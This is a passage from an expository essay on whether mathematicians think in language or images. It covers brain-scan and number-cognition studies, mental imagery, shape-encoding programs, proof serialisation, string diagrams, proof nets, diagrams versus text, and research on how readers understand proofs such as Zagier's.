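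Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued more broadly in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that language isn't necessary for thought, because people with aphasia can reason, and isn't sufficient either, because some people speak fluently but reason poorly. They also pointed to features that make languages efficient for communication, such as the tendency of common words to be short.

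Kean and colleagues still accept that words can help people think by letting them store partial results outside the head, but they say numerals and diagrams can do this too. On this account, Feynman was doing his work on the paper, but the paper would have helped whether or not he was writing in a language.

### Learning to count

S.A. and G.S. had used language for decades before losing it in their forties, so their cases show that an adult can reason without much language, but not that a child could learn to reason that way.

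There is good evidence that children need something like number words for exact numbers. The Mundurukú, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have number words only up to about five. Pierre Pica, Dehaene and colleagues reported in 2004 that Mundurukú speakers could compare and add large groups of dots approximately, much as French speakers could, but struggled to subtract exactly when the starting number was above four or five.

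The Pirahã, another Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers, not even for one. Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson found in 2008 that Pirahã speakers could set out a row of objects to match one they could see, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. They therefore seemed to understand that two groups can match exactly, but they lacked a way to keep track of a number once the objects were out of sight. The researchers described number words as a technology for doing this.

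The case of homesigners in Nicaragua makes it less likely that people struggle with large exact numbers just because they rarely need to use them. Homesigners are deaf adults who never learned a conventional language and communicate with their own gestures, but they have jobs and use money. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 that homesigners used their fingers to communicate numbers, but often got the number slightly wrong when it was larger than three. Hearing Nicaraguans without schooling, and deaf people who had learned a sign language, did not have this difficulty. So living among people who count isn't enough. People probably need to learn a counting sequence, which can be signed or spoken.

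An approximate sense of quantity would not help with the theorem about odd numbers, which holds only if each border is exactly two dots longer than the last. *Semantic Cognition and Mathematics Understanding* (2026) argues that this sense, which people have without being taught, also doesn't explain how children discover that each word in the counting sequence means exactly one more than the word before.

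Language may also affect how adults remember arithmetic. In a study published in 2001, Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin taught Russian-English bilinguals new sums in one of their two languages. People were slower to give exact answers in the other language, but no slower to give approximate ones. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review, describes a patient with aphasia and a poor memory for words who was very bad at recalling arithmetic facts but excellent at deriving them from other facts. Someone who can't recall 6 × 7, for example, could still get it by adding 6 to 6 × 6.

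This is hard to reconcile with the finding that memorised algebra barely activates mathematicians' language areas. One possibility is that mathematicians use the identities so often that they no longer recite them. Another is that a memorised sum is stored as a string of sounds. Kean and colleagues note that repeating syllables or words mainly engages areas for hearing and producing speech, which are outside the language network. If so, someone could recite a times table in their head with little activity in the language network.

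Children may need language to acquire exact number but be able to do without it as adults. Amalric and Dehaene say that their results don't exclude this, and that testing it would require scanning people while they learn. Even if it's true, it wouldn't follow that adults think in words. A student can learn what a torus is from a drawing and later use the idea without having to picture the drawing each time.

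### What a quiet language network leaves open

Hadamard's mathematicians described concentrated work on unsolved problems, whereas the volunteers in Paris had a few seconds to judge a statement that somebody else had written. The volunteers didn't have to find a proof, write out a page of algebra or discuss an idea with a colleague. A mathematician might need language for any of these, even if they don't need it to see that a claim about compact groups is false.

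The evidence on experts also comes from fewer than thirty mathematicians, all of whom worked with one research group. fMRI is slow, so it could easily miss a single word that came to a mathematician at the decisive moment, as Pólya said happened to him. Kean and colleagues accept that recordings from inside the skull might pick up brief uses of language that fMRI can't.

Low activity in the language network doesn't show that mathematical thought is visual. The intraparietal sulci are involved in judging space, which fits what many mathematicians say about their own thinking. But they also respond to numbers, and nearby parietal areas help direct the eyes and hands, so we can't infer from activity there what a person was thinking. The scans would look much the same whether mathematicians were manipulating shapes, imagined symbols, or statements in an inner code.

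### Are mental images pictures?

Even when people report seeing something in their heads, it is unclear what that something is. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects built from cubes and asked whether they showed the same object. In the matching pairs, one object was a rotated version of the other. People took about one second longer to answer for every 60 degrees of rotation, as if they were turning the object in their minds at a constant speed.

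The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn took results like this as evidence that mental images are picture-like. He meant that the parts of an image stand for parts of the object, and that distances within the image correspond to distances on the object, not that there is a screen in the head for somebody to look at. When people memorised a map of an island and imagined moving from one landmark to another, they took longer to reach landmarks that were further away.

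Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist and philosopher, thought the underlying representation was more like a description, which lists an object's parts and how they are related. On his view, people know that real objects take time to turn and that longer journeys take longer, so when they are asked to imagine an object turning or a journey, they act out what they know would happen. He reported that when people only had to give the direction from one landmark to another, without imagining the journey, distance no longer affected how long they took.

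Reaction times alone probably can't settle this. John Anderson argued in 1978 that a theory of mental pictures and a theory of mental descriptions can predict the same times if they assume different mental operations. Kosslyn later turned to brain scans, which showed that imagery can activate visual areas laid out like a map of what the eyes see. The mathematicians whose visual cortex was active when they judged facts about the circle fit this pattern. Pylyshyn could still reply that this activity accompanies the thinking without contributing to it.

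The picture theory is also distinct from the idea that imagery is visual. Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback found in 1976 that people blind from birth, comparing shapes by touch, also took longer when the angle between the shapes was larger. Turning an object in the mind, however people do it, doesn't require ever having seen anything.

Hadamard's image of Euclid's proof fits neither the linguistic nor the visual view well. Since the image contained nothing about primes or remainders, he must have held the content of the proof in some other form. He said the steps of the argument were at the fringe of his consciousness, but didn't say what form they took.

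### An inner code for shapes

They might have been in the inner code that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a language of thought, in a 1975 book of that name. One argument for such a code is that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. For example, anyone who can think that 3 divides 6 can also think that 6 divides 3, and see that it's false. We'd expect this if the mind stores "3", "6" and "divides" separately and can combine them in either order. Another argument is that it's hard to see how a picture could express "not" or "for every" without a further rule for reading it.

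Kean and colleagues claim in their paper's title that the language of thought is not natural language (a language such as English). Their results support the "not natural language" part, but not the existence of a language of thought. They mention rival theories, in which people might reason by building and inspecting spatial models of a problem, or by fitting it to templates from past experience. In the version of the language of thought they find most promising, thoughts are small programs that can also handle probabilities. They leave testing these theories against each other to future scanning studies.

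Geometry offers a more direct test, because the inner-code hypothesis predicts which shapes people should find easy. In a 2021 study, Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues showed people six four-sided shapes at a time. Five were the same shape at different sizes and rotations, and the sixth had one corner in the wrong place. The researchers used eleven basic shapes, ranging from a square to a quadrilateral with no parallel sides, equal sides or right angles.

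People found the odd one out among quadrilaterals more easily when the basic shape was regular. This was true of French adults, kindergarten children, and Himba adults in rural Namibia with little formal education. The researchers also trained baboons, which learned to find the odd one out among other kinds of images but did no better with squares than with irregular quadrilaterals. A neural network for recognising objects predicted the baboons' mistakes fairly well. To predict the humans' mistakes, the researchers needed a model that recorded exact properties, such as whether two sides were parallel.

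The next step was to say what the code might look like. In 2022 Sablé-Meyer, Kevin Ellis, Joshua Tenenbaum and Dehaene proposed that people store a shape as a short program for drawing it, with instructions to draw, turn and repeat. A simplified version shows why regular shapes would be easier:

| Shape | Program | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Repeat four times: draw a side, turn a right angle | 3 |
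| Rectangle | Repeat twice: draw a long side, turn a right angle, draw a short side, turn a right angle | 5 |
| Irregular quadrilateral | Draw, turn, draw, turn, draw, turn, draw, with a new length or angle each time | 7 |

The theory predicts that the longer a shape's shortest program is, the harder the shape will be to remember, and the researchers found this for a much wider range of drawings. In his Collège de France lecture *Le rôle de l'éducation et de l'expérience visuelle dans l'intuition géométrique*, Dehaene (2024) said that people also judge shapes with shorter descriptions to be simpler. He suggested that the effect of regularity seems to be universal among humans.

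If this is right, seeing a square partly involves finding a rule. The square would be visual, since it comes in through the eyes and has a shape, but the mind would store it in something that works like a language. The mental image could then be the result of running the program. This is fairly close to Kosslyn's own theory, in which the mind generates images from information in long-term memory, some of it in the form of descriptions.

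The evidence that people store shapes as programs is weaker than the evidence that regularity matters. Any system that stores regular shapes compactly would find squares easier than irregular quadrilaterals, whether or not it used instructions like "repeat". In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues reported that large neural networks trained on huge numbers of images also show a more human-like sensitivity to regularity, though nobody had built a drawing language into them. The difference between the baboons and the humans still needs explaining, but the explanation may not require a code made of symbols. Even if people store a square as a program, Euclid's proof would need a much richer code that could express "every prime up to 11" and "leaves a remainder of 1".

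## How an argument becomes a line of text

Whatever form a proof takes in the mind, a writer has to put its steps in some order to publish it, and the logic often leaves that order open. Take the numbers 12, 102, 1002, 10002 and so on, which consist of a 1, then any number of zeros, then a 2. All of them are divisible by 6. One proof has seven steps, six of which form two separate chains:

| Divisible by 2 | Divisible by 3 |
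|---|---|
| A1. The last digit is 2. | B1. The digits are a 1, a 2 and otherwise zeros. |
| A2. So the last digit is even. | B2. So the digits add up to 3. |
| A3. So the number is divisible by 2. | B3. So the number is divisible by 3. |

The seventh step, C, uses A3 and B3: a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

A dependency graph of this proof has a point for each step and arrows showing which earlier steps it uses. The arrows run down each column and meet at C. A written version has to keep the A steps in order, keep the B steps in order and put C last, but it can mix the two chains in any way. The A steps can take any three of the first six places, so there are 20 possible orders. With ten steps in each chain, there would be 184,756.

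Hardly anyone would use most of these orders, because only two of the 20 keep each chain in one piece, and a proof that kept switching between chains would be hard to follow. But even a sensible order distorts the graph. If the A steps come first, A3 ends up next to B1, which is unrelated to it, and three sentences away from C, which depends on it. Every order separates either A3 or B3 from C, because only one sentence can come immediately before C.

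Writers can restore the lost links in several ways. They can label a step and cite it later, as in "by A3", when it is no longer in view. They can also repeat a distant step where the reader needs it, as in "Recall that the number is even". A lemma, a smaller result with its own proof, lets the reader remember the conclusion of a chain of steps and forget the rest. Thurston says mathematicians also break proofs into intermediate results in their heads, to avoid holding too much logic at once. *Proofs Without Syntax* (Hughes, 2006) includes the graph itself, a diagram of how the paper's lemmas and theorems depend on one another.

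Text with enough labels can record a dependency graph completely, as a list of entries like "C uses A3 and B3". Shuffling the entries wouldn't change the graph. But prose always comes in some order, and the reader has to work out which neighbouring sentences are actually connected.

### One drawing, two formulas

Algebra has an exact version of this problem. Suppose one process adds 1 to a number and then doubles it, while a separate process squares another number and then subtracts 3. Call these four operations f, g, h and k. Mathematicians write g∘f for "f and then g", and put ⊗ between processes that run side by side. There are two natural ways to write the whole thing:

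- **(g∘f)⊗(k∘h)** describes the first process from start to finish, and beside it the second.
- **(g⊗k)∘(f⊗h)** describes the first stage of both processes, followed by the second stage of both.

If the starting numbers are 3 and 5, the first formula takes 3 to 4 and then to 8, and takes 5 to 25 and then to 22. The second takes the pair (3, 5) to (4, 25) and then to (8, 22). The results always agree, but the formulas are different strings of symbols, so algebra needs a rule, the interchange law, to make them equal.

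A string diagram removes the need for the rule. You draw a wire for each process, running from left to right, with a box on it for each operation. The boxes f and g sit on one wire, and h and k on the other. The first formula describes this drawing wire by wire and the second describes it stage by stage, so there is no need to prove them equal. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) gives other equations that don't need to be stated in a diagram, such as (h∘g)∘f = h∘(g∘f), because both sides are drawn as the same three boxes on a wire, without brackets.

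André Joyal and Ross Street proved that an equation between two formulas follows from the axioms for such processes exactly when you can turn one formula's drawing into the other's by sliding the boxes about, without letting anything cross or come loose from the edges. The drawings therefore don't make different things look the same. Selinger (2009) notes in *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories* that the proof covers only movements in which every wire keeps running from left to right. *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016) concludes that the drawings can serve as proofs of equations.

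According to Selinger, this notation developed from the way physicists write combinations of matrices. They attach letters to each matrix, and a letter that occurs twice marks where the output of one matrix feeds into another. The matrices can be written in any order because the letters show how they are connected. Roger Penrose drew a line between each pair of matching letters, which made the letters unnecessary because the lines showed the same connections.

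Formulas are still better for some tasks. Selinger notes that it is easier to check whether a new system obeys the laws with a short list of axioms than with the drawings. Joyal and Street's definition also relies on continuous movement, which is difficult to program into a theorem prover, so *Rewriting Context-free Families of String Diagrams* (2017) replaces the drawings with graphs made of separate points and links.

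### Proofs with the order left out

Logicians have tried to do the same thing for whole proofs. In the sequent calculus, a standard system of formal proof, each line follows from earlier lines by a rule. Suppose a proof has reached the statements P, Q, R and S, and the conclusion needs them in the form "P or Q" and "R or S". One step joins P to Q and another joins R to S. Neither step depends on the other, but the writer has to put one of them first, so there are two formal proofs where most mathematicians would see one.

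Girard (1987) introduced linear logic, which keeps track of how many times a proof uses each assumption. He also introduced proof nets, which leave out choices about the order of the rules, as if the 20 versions of the divisibility proof were a single object. In the simplest part of linear logic, a net shows each statement as a tree of its parts, with links that pair each basic statement with its negation. According to *Canonical Proof Nets for Intuitionistic Multiplicative Linear Logic* (2026), this is enough to identify the proof. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* states that two sequent proofs have the same net if and only if you can turn one into the other by trivial swaps in the order of the rules.

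Turning a net back into a line of text requires a theorem called sequentialisation. Some graphs look like nets but don't come from any proof, so logicians first need a test for the correct ones. The theorem guarantees that every net that passes comes from at least one sequential proof. *Yeo's Theorem for Locally Colored Graphs* (2026) describes the usual way to prove it. The smallest nets are obviously proofs. Any larger net splits somewhere into smaller nets that also pass the test, so you turn each into a sequential proof and join the results. In the divisibility proof, the split would come at C.

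There are also stages between a graph and a line. Di Giamberardino and Faggian start with a net and gradually add constraints on the order. In the divisibility proof, requiring A1 to come before B1 would cut the 20 orders to 10, and requiring A3 to come before B1 would leave just one.

Proof nets work best in a logic that is too weak for most mathematics. They have difficulty with contraction, which lets a proof use an assumption more than once, and weakening, which lets it ignore one. Ordinary proofs routinely do both. Even the logical constants called units, which behave like the 1 in multiplication, cause problems. The usual fix adds extra links called jumps, but then two proofs that differ only by a trivial reordering can have different nets again. *Canonical Proof Nets for Intuitionistic Multiplicative Linear Logic* avoids this for an intuitionistic version of the logic, but the classical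 version still has the problem.

Hughes found a way to handle reuse and neglect in ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". His example is Peirce's law, ((p⇒q)⇒p)⇒p, where the arrow means "implies". He prints a 45-line proof in a standard undergraduate system, noting that a shorter one may exist, and then proves the law with a small graph. Written with only "and", "or" and "not", the law becomes "((not p or q) and not p) or p". The graph pairs each "not p" with the final p, so it uses that p twice, and it ignores q.

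*Canonical Proof nets for Classical Logic* (2012) describes the method as a linear proof with an added map, which accounts for assumptions that are used more than once or not at all. Hughes proved that a proposition is true in this logic if and only if it has such a graph, and a computer can check the graph efficiently. *Combinatorial Proofs and Decomposition Theorems for First-order Logic* (2021) develops a version that includes "for every" and "there exists".

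The 45-line proof makes text look harder to follow than it is. Peirce's law can be proved briefly in prose: if p is true, the last part of the rewritten version is true, and if p is false, "not p" makes both halves of the first part true. A reader can follow this without a graph. The 45-line proof is long because it uses a system with only three axiom schemes and one rule, which logicians like for its economy but which is poorly suited to explanation. The graph does make it clear that q is irrelevant, which is hard to see in the 45 lines because q appears repeatedly.

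### The same information, more work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, separated two kinds of equivalence to explain why someone would prefer a diagram even if a text with enough labels can contain everything in it. Two representations are informationally equivalent if you could construct each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is quick and easy to draw from the other.

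Their first example is a physics problem. A weight hangs from a rope that goes over pulley A and down to a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which goes over pulley B, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C is attached to the second weight and helps hold it up. If everything is in balance, how many times heavier is the second weight than the first?

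Most people find this hard to follow without a sketch, though the reasoning is easy. If the first weight is 1, its rope pulls with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so the second rope has to hold up 2. That rope pulls with 2 on each side of pulley C, so pulley C lifts the second weight with 4. The first rope adds 1, so the second weight is 5.

Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of simple statements, such as which weight hangs from which rope, and counted the checks a solver would make when searching the list in order for what each step required. The first step took 25 checks, since the solver had to make sure that the first weight didn't hang from any other rope, and all seven steps took 138. They then sorted the same statements by location, as in a diagram, so that a solver looking at a pulley could immediately use everything attached to it. Each step now led to a neighbouring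 place, which removed almost all the searching. The diagram also needed fewer labels because it shows each weight in one place, while in the list only the name "W2" shows that two distant statements are about the same weight.

The second example is from geometry. Two lines cross between a pair of parallel lines, and one bisects the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two resulting triangles have the same size and shape. The description mentions no angles, and the triangles appear only in the statement to be proved. In Larkin and Simon's computer version, the problem began as 15 entries. The program had to add 78 more for the points, segments, angles and triangles that anyone would see in a drawing before it could apply the geometry, which added only 10.

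Both forms required four geometrical inferences. The difference was in finding and recognising what to apply them to. That may be why a correct written proof can feel much harder than the idea behind it.

The figure of 138 is a count from a model, not a measurement of people. Larkin and Simon assumed a reader who searches through a list with no index, and a reader with a good memory would do better. They also assumed that the eye picks out the angles and triangles with almost no effort, which seems roughly right for a drawing of four lines but not for a crowded one.

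Larkin and Simon put "sometimes" in their title because a diagram helps only if it groups the things that people use together and the viewer knows what to look for. An expert chess player sees an open file, a column with no pawns, where a beginner sees some empty squares. Larkin and Simon thought that symbols work the same way for people used to them. A logician given "A" and "A implies B" simply sees B. So text should take an expert less effort to follow than it takes a student.

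### A few minutes or twenty pages

Thurston noticed that someone who proves an important theorem can often explain the solution to a colleague in the same subfield in a few minutes. Explaining it to an audience from the subfield takes an hour-long lecture. The paper is 15 or 20 pages long, and members of the subfield need hours or perhaps days to read and understand it.

He attributed the difference to the number of channels people use in conversation. They gesture, draw, make sound effects and interrupt each other, so they can spend their time on whatever the listener finds difficult. Lecturers are more inhibited and tend to stick to a plan, and papers are more formal still. An author also can't see when a reader is puzzled, so has to include things that any particular reader might not need.

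How long an explanation takes depends heavily on who is listening. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture to begin to understand them. For other parts, the reverse was true. A short explanation therefore relies on years of shared training. It may also give the listener less than a proof, since someone who has understood the idea may be wrong in thinking they can fill in the details.

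Even a long mathematics paper usually leaves out the dead ends. In *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a computer scientist describes spending weeks on a proof and writing up only the last day's work. Such omissions may matter for machines that learn from papers as well as for students.

The reasons for a mathematician's choices are often missing from the text too. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh quotes the American mathematician Edward Huntington on a system of logic that begins with symbols for "and" and "not" and then defines "a or b" as "not (not a and not b)". Nothing in the axioms explains why that combination should have a name, or requires anyone to ask the questions that the theorems answer. Huntington attributed these choices to human volition and thought they belonged to philosophy. Venkatesh says that mathematicians still discuss this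 human side of the subject mostly in private rather than in print.

A proof can also be complete without showing which steps matter. Avigad (2023) points out in *The design of mathematical language* that the rules of a formal system determine whether a step is justified, but not which of the many possible steps deserve attention. A dependency graph doesn't show this either. The main idea of the divisibility proof is to split 6 into 2 and 3, but the graph represents it as a point like any other. Serialisation doesn't require any of these omissions, since a line of text can include the motive, the failed attempts and a sentence beginning "the key point is".

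In his early papers on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, Thurston assumed background knowledge that many readers didn't have. He also included cryptic hints, such as a remark that a certain quantity "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. He blamed this partly on the papers and partly on his proving so many of the theorems that others could have got credit for.

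Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he wrote notes in which he tried to communicate his real thoughts, and the mailing list grew to about 1200. Readers found the notes inspiring but still had to work out the details themselves. They told him that their seminar had just spent three weeks doing this for one section.

### What writing adds

Writing a proof out also shows people where they are wrong. Thurston's example of how experts judge a proof is Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles announced in June 1993. In an essay that reached the editors that October, Thurston wrote that the experts soon came to believe the proof was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. In December Wiles acknowledged a serious gap, which had come to light while a referee was questioning him about the manuscript. He got round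 it the following September, with help from Richard Taylor. The experts were right about the theorem and most of the ideas, but the proof that had convinced them didn't work.

A distrust of unwritten ideas shaped modern mathematics. In the late nineteenth century, mathematicians discovered paradoxes about infinite sets and functions that behaved in ways nobody had imagined. David Hilbert responded in 1899 by setting out axioms for geometry from which every theorem had to follow, whatever the words meant. He is supposed to have said that one should be able to replace points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer glasses. Venkatesh calls this a forced externalisation of thought, in which people replace the objects in their minds with written ones that they handle by fixed rules. He adds that nobody would understand geometry written about tables and chairs. The two vocabularies are equivalent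 mathematically but not psychologically, much as Larkin and Simon's list and diagram held the same information but took different amounts of work to use.

Writing also lets people work with more than they can keep in mind at once. Zaker (2019), in *A memory theoretic approach for investigating the roles of language and intuition*, describes paper and blackboards as extra memory for the brain, which can keep only a little information active at once. Few people can work out 3927 × 253 in their heads. On paper it becomes 11,781 + 196,350 + 785,400, or 993,531, and you only have to think about a few digits at a time. Feynman's objection that he had done his work on the paper makes sense here, because if the intermediate results never existed anywhere else, the paper can't be a record of thinking that was already finished.

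Zaker also argues that careful calculation relies on inner speech, which scans of quick true-or-false judgements could easily miss. In the experiments he reviews, people became worse at counting when they had to keep saying something irrelevant. This is good evidence that people use inner speech to keep track of things in arithmetic, but not that the mathematical ideas themselves are in sentences.

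Good notation helps people reason as well as record results. Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced the sign ≡ for numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, and made it look like an equals sign because the two relations behave similarly. Since 10 and 1 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, we write 10 ≡ 1. Then 10³ ≡ 1³ = 1, so 1002 = 10³ + 2 ≡ 3 ≡ 0, and 1002 is divisible by 3. Anyone used to equations can do this almost without thinking, and the same reasoning explains why adding up a number's digits shows whether it is divisible by 3. The extra stroke is a reminder that the rules for equations don't always apply. For remainders on division by 6, 2 × 1 ≡ 2 × 4, but you can't cancel the 2s, because 1 and 4 leave different remainders.

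Huntington did something similar when he circled the plus and multiplication signs in his axioms. The circles reminded readers to assume nothing about the symbols beyond the axioms, while the familiar signs inside suggested the most useful way to think about them.

Words can do this as well. Mathematicians can treat functions as points in a space and talk about the distance between them. If f is at most 1 away from g, g is at most 1 away from h, and f and h are exactly 2 apart, then g must be halfway between f and h. Venkatesh notes that this is obvious if you think of points, but hard to show with integrals if you write out the definitions. The sentence about distance works by getting the reader to think spatially.

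Language can also leave out details that a drawing has to include. Any triangle you draw has particular dimensions, but Avigad explains that if an argument depends only on a figure being a triangle, calling it "a triangle" lets the reader forget them for the moment. Some of the detail lost when an argument is written down was a distraction, and a proof that doesn't mention a triangle's dimensions applies to every triangle.

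These examples suggest that mathematicians think partly in the notation they write, but they don't show that the writing always comes first. As Hadamard would have expected, Venkatesh and his co-authors worked out much of the theory of hyperspherical varieties before they had the five axioms that now define these objects. They worked from a stock of examples, some ways of making new ones and a list of properties that every example should have.

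Written mathematics also depends on where symbols sit on the page, not only on their order in a line. Long multiplication requires keeping the digits in columns, and in a fraction or an exponent, a number's position determines its role. Even spaces, which have no official meaning, affect how people read a formula. In experiments published in 2007, David Landy and Robert Goldstone asked people to judge whether equations were valid, which required them to multiply before adding. People were most accurate when the layout, such as the spacing between symbols, grouped the same terms as the rules did. In 2+3 × 4, the spacing groups the 2 with the 3, which would give 20, but the correct answer is 14.

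## How readers get the idea back from the page

In 1985 Lance Fortnow, a new graduate student in computer science, worked through a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

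Poincaré had described the same experience. Some people are satisfied once they have checked each step, he wrote, but most also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Until they know, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) quotes this passage and applies it to Don Zagier's one-sentence proof, published in 1990.

Zagier proves that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, three triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) satisfy x² + 4yz = 13: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs the triples and leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z pairs them in another way. Because the number is odd, this must also leave at least one over, and any triple left over has y = z. Here it is (3, 1, 1),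 so 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

The swap is easy to follow. The other pairing uses three formulas for different cases, one of which turns (x, y, z) into (x + 2z, z, y − x − z). You can check with school algebra that the formulas work, but hardly anyone would guess them.

### Plans and abilities

Hamami and Morris hold that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its plan. Zagier's overall strategy is clear from the text. He shows that the number of triples is odd, then uses that to force one with y = z. But a plan should also explain why each part is there, and Zagier's sentence gives no reason for the three formulas. On this account, a reader who has checked everything understands the overall strategy but not why the formulas are there, which seems right.

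Mathematicians later found a picture that explains Zagier's formulas. It shows each triple as a square of side x with a y-by-z rectangle against each of its four sides, like the sails of a windmill. The total area is x² + 4yz, which is 13 here. The triple (3, 1, 1) is a three-by-three square with one extra cell on each side, and (1, 3, 1) is a single cell with four strips of three around it. When the rectangles are placed correctly, these two figures have the same outline, cut up in different ways. The formulas switch between the two ways of cutting it. The remaining triple, (1, 1, 3), is a cross that can be cut only one way, so it has no partner.

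Zagier probably didn't find the formulas this way, since he was simplifying an earlier proof by Roger Heath-Brown. A reader can therefore work out a plan that makes sense of a proof without learning what its author was thinking.

In *Understanding Proofs* (2008), Avigad instead treats understanding as a collection of abilities. Gupta and Pruthi apply three of them to Zagier's proof: giving an overview, separating the key step from the routine ones, and explaining why the steps are natural. Another ability is knowing where the proof needs each of its assumptions. For instance, a reader with this ability can explain what goes wrong if you try the proof on 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 but isn't prime.

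The triples that Zagier's rule leaves over are those with x = y, so x(x + 4z) = 21. Since 21 is both 1 × 21 and 3 × 7, there are two of them, (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1). The total number of triples is therefore even, so the swap doesn't have to leave any over. Indeed, 21 is not the sum of two squares. The proof works for primes because a prime has only one such factorisation.

The two accounts agree fairly well on this example, because someone who knows the windmill picture would find most of these tasks easier. Abilities are easier to test than a plan, though a student could memorise the answer about 21. A plan may better explain why someone with one of the abilities usually has several.

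### Testing what readers have understood

Education researchers needed questions that they could put in an exam. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics*, proposed seven kinds, three about individual statements and four about the proof as a whole. For Zagier's proof, they might look like this:

| What the question tests | Possible question |
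|---|---|
| Meaning of a statement | Which triples satisfy x² + 4yz = 17? |
| Logical role of a statement | Is the oddness of the number of triples an assumption or a conclusion? |
| Justification | Why must the swap leave a triple over? |
| Summary | What is the main idea, in a sentence or two? |
| Structure | Which part shows that the number is odd, and which part uses it? |
| Transfer | Can you use pairing to show that a number with an odd number of divisors is a square? |
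| Example | How does the argument run for 17? |

The transfer question can be answered by pairing each divisor d of a number n with n/d. If the number of divisors is odd, some d must equal n/d, so n = d². A student who has only memorised Zagier's formulas would be unlikely to find this. Fortnow could presumably have answered the questions about individual statements in 1985, but his adviser was asking for the summary.

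In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged whether short arguments were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, probably because they were working out why one line followed from the other, which proofs often don't state.

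The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was valid, so expert readers don't all get the same thing from a proof. The study also found little sign that they skimmed a proof for its structure before reading it in detail, although many mathematicians say they do this. Keith Weber and Mejía-Ramos disputed Inglis and Alcock's interpretation of the eye movements. The task might matter too, since someone checking a short argument for mistakes has less reason to skim than someone opening a forty-page paper.

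If experts understand proofs by supplying the missing reasons, students might improve by doing the same. Mark Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) tested this in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*. Their booklet contained no new mathematics. It taught students to stop after each line and explain it using earlier lines or things they already knew, rather than just rephrasing it. Among 76 undergraduates, those who were trained gave better explanations and scored almost a standard deviation higher on a comprehension test. A second experiment, with eye tracking, found that trained students read with more effort. In a third, 107 students spent 15 minutes of a lecture on either the training or other material, and the trained students still had an advantage about three weeks later.

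Another approach is to put the missing explanations into the presentation. Alcock and Inglis, in *Visual Considerations in the Presentation of Mathematical Proofs*, point out that lecturers explain much more aloud and with their hands than they write down, and that students' notes usually omit the gestures. In a case study of a real analysis lecture, Kristen Lew and colleagues (2016) found that the professor made the main points aloud but wrote few of them on the board, and that students missed most of them.

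Alcock and Inglis describe the e-Proof, a resource meant to preserve this information. It shows a written proof on a screen, greys out the parts that aren't under discussion, and draws boxes and arrows as a recorded lecturer explains how the lines connect. The lecturer might explain that a "+ 1" is there to avoid dividing by zero.

E-Proofs did not help students learn as intended. In *Multimedia Resources Designed to Support Learning from Written Proofs*, Somali Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) gave some students an e-Proof and others the ordinary written version. The groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but the e-Proof group remembered less on a later one. This may have been because students with an e-Proof put less effort into reading when the commentary wasn't playing, as an eye-tracking study found.

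Both the booklet and the e-Proofs directed attention to the logical connections between lines, but the booklet left students to work those connections out for themselves. The experiments didn't compare the two directly, but together they suggest that reconstruction depends partly on the reader's effort, and that a clearer presentation can reduce that effort without increasing understanding. Fortnow reports a similar opinion from the computer scientist Noam Nisan, who told him that a badly written proof can lead to better understanding because the reader has to figure out the details, though Fortnow adds that this is no excuse for writing badly.

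It is less clear whether adding a diagram to a proof helps. Beitlich, Obersteiner and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Pictures in Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eyes of mathematically trained readers and found that they used the pictures, looking back and forth between picture and text, but this doesn't establish that they understood more. Jennifer Cooper, Pooja Sidney and Martha Alibali (2018) measured performance directly, though on trigonometry problems rather than proofs. Undergraduates solved more problems correctly with a diagram, and the benefit was larger for those with a more positive attitude to mathematics. Larkin and Simon would have expected a diagram to help with such problems because it puts related facts next to each other. Zagier's proof needs a diagram for a different purpose, to supply a reason missing from the text, and the trigonometry experiment provides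 little evidence about that use.

### When the proof comes first

In 2026 professional mathematicians were repeatedly in the same position as Fortnow when he was a student, because AI systems had produced results that people could check but not yet explain.

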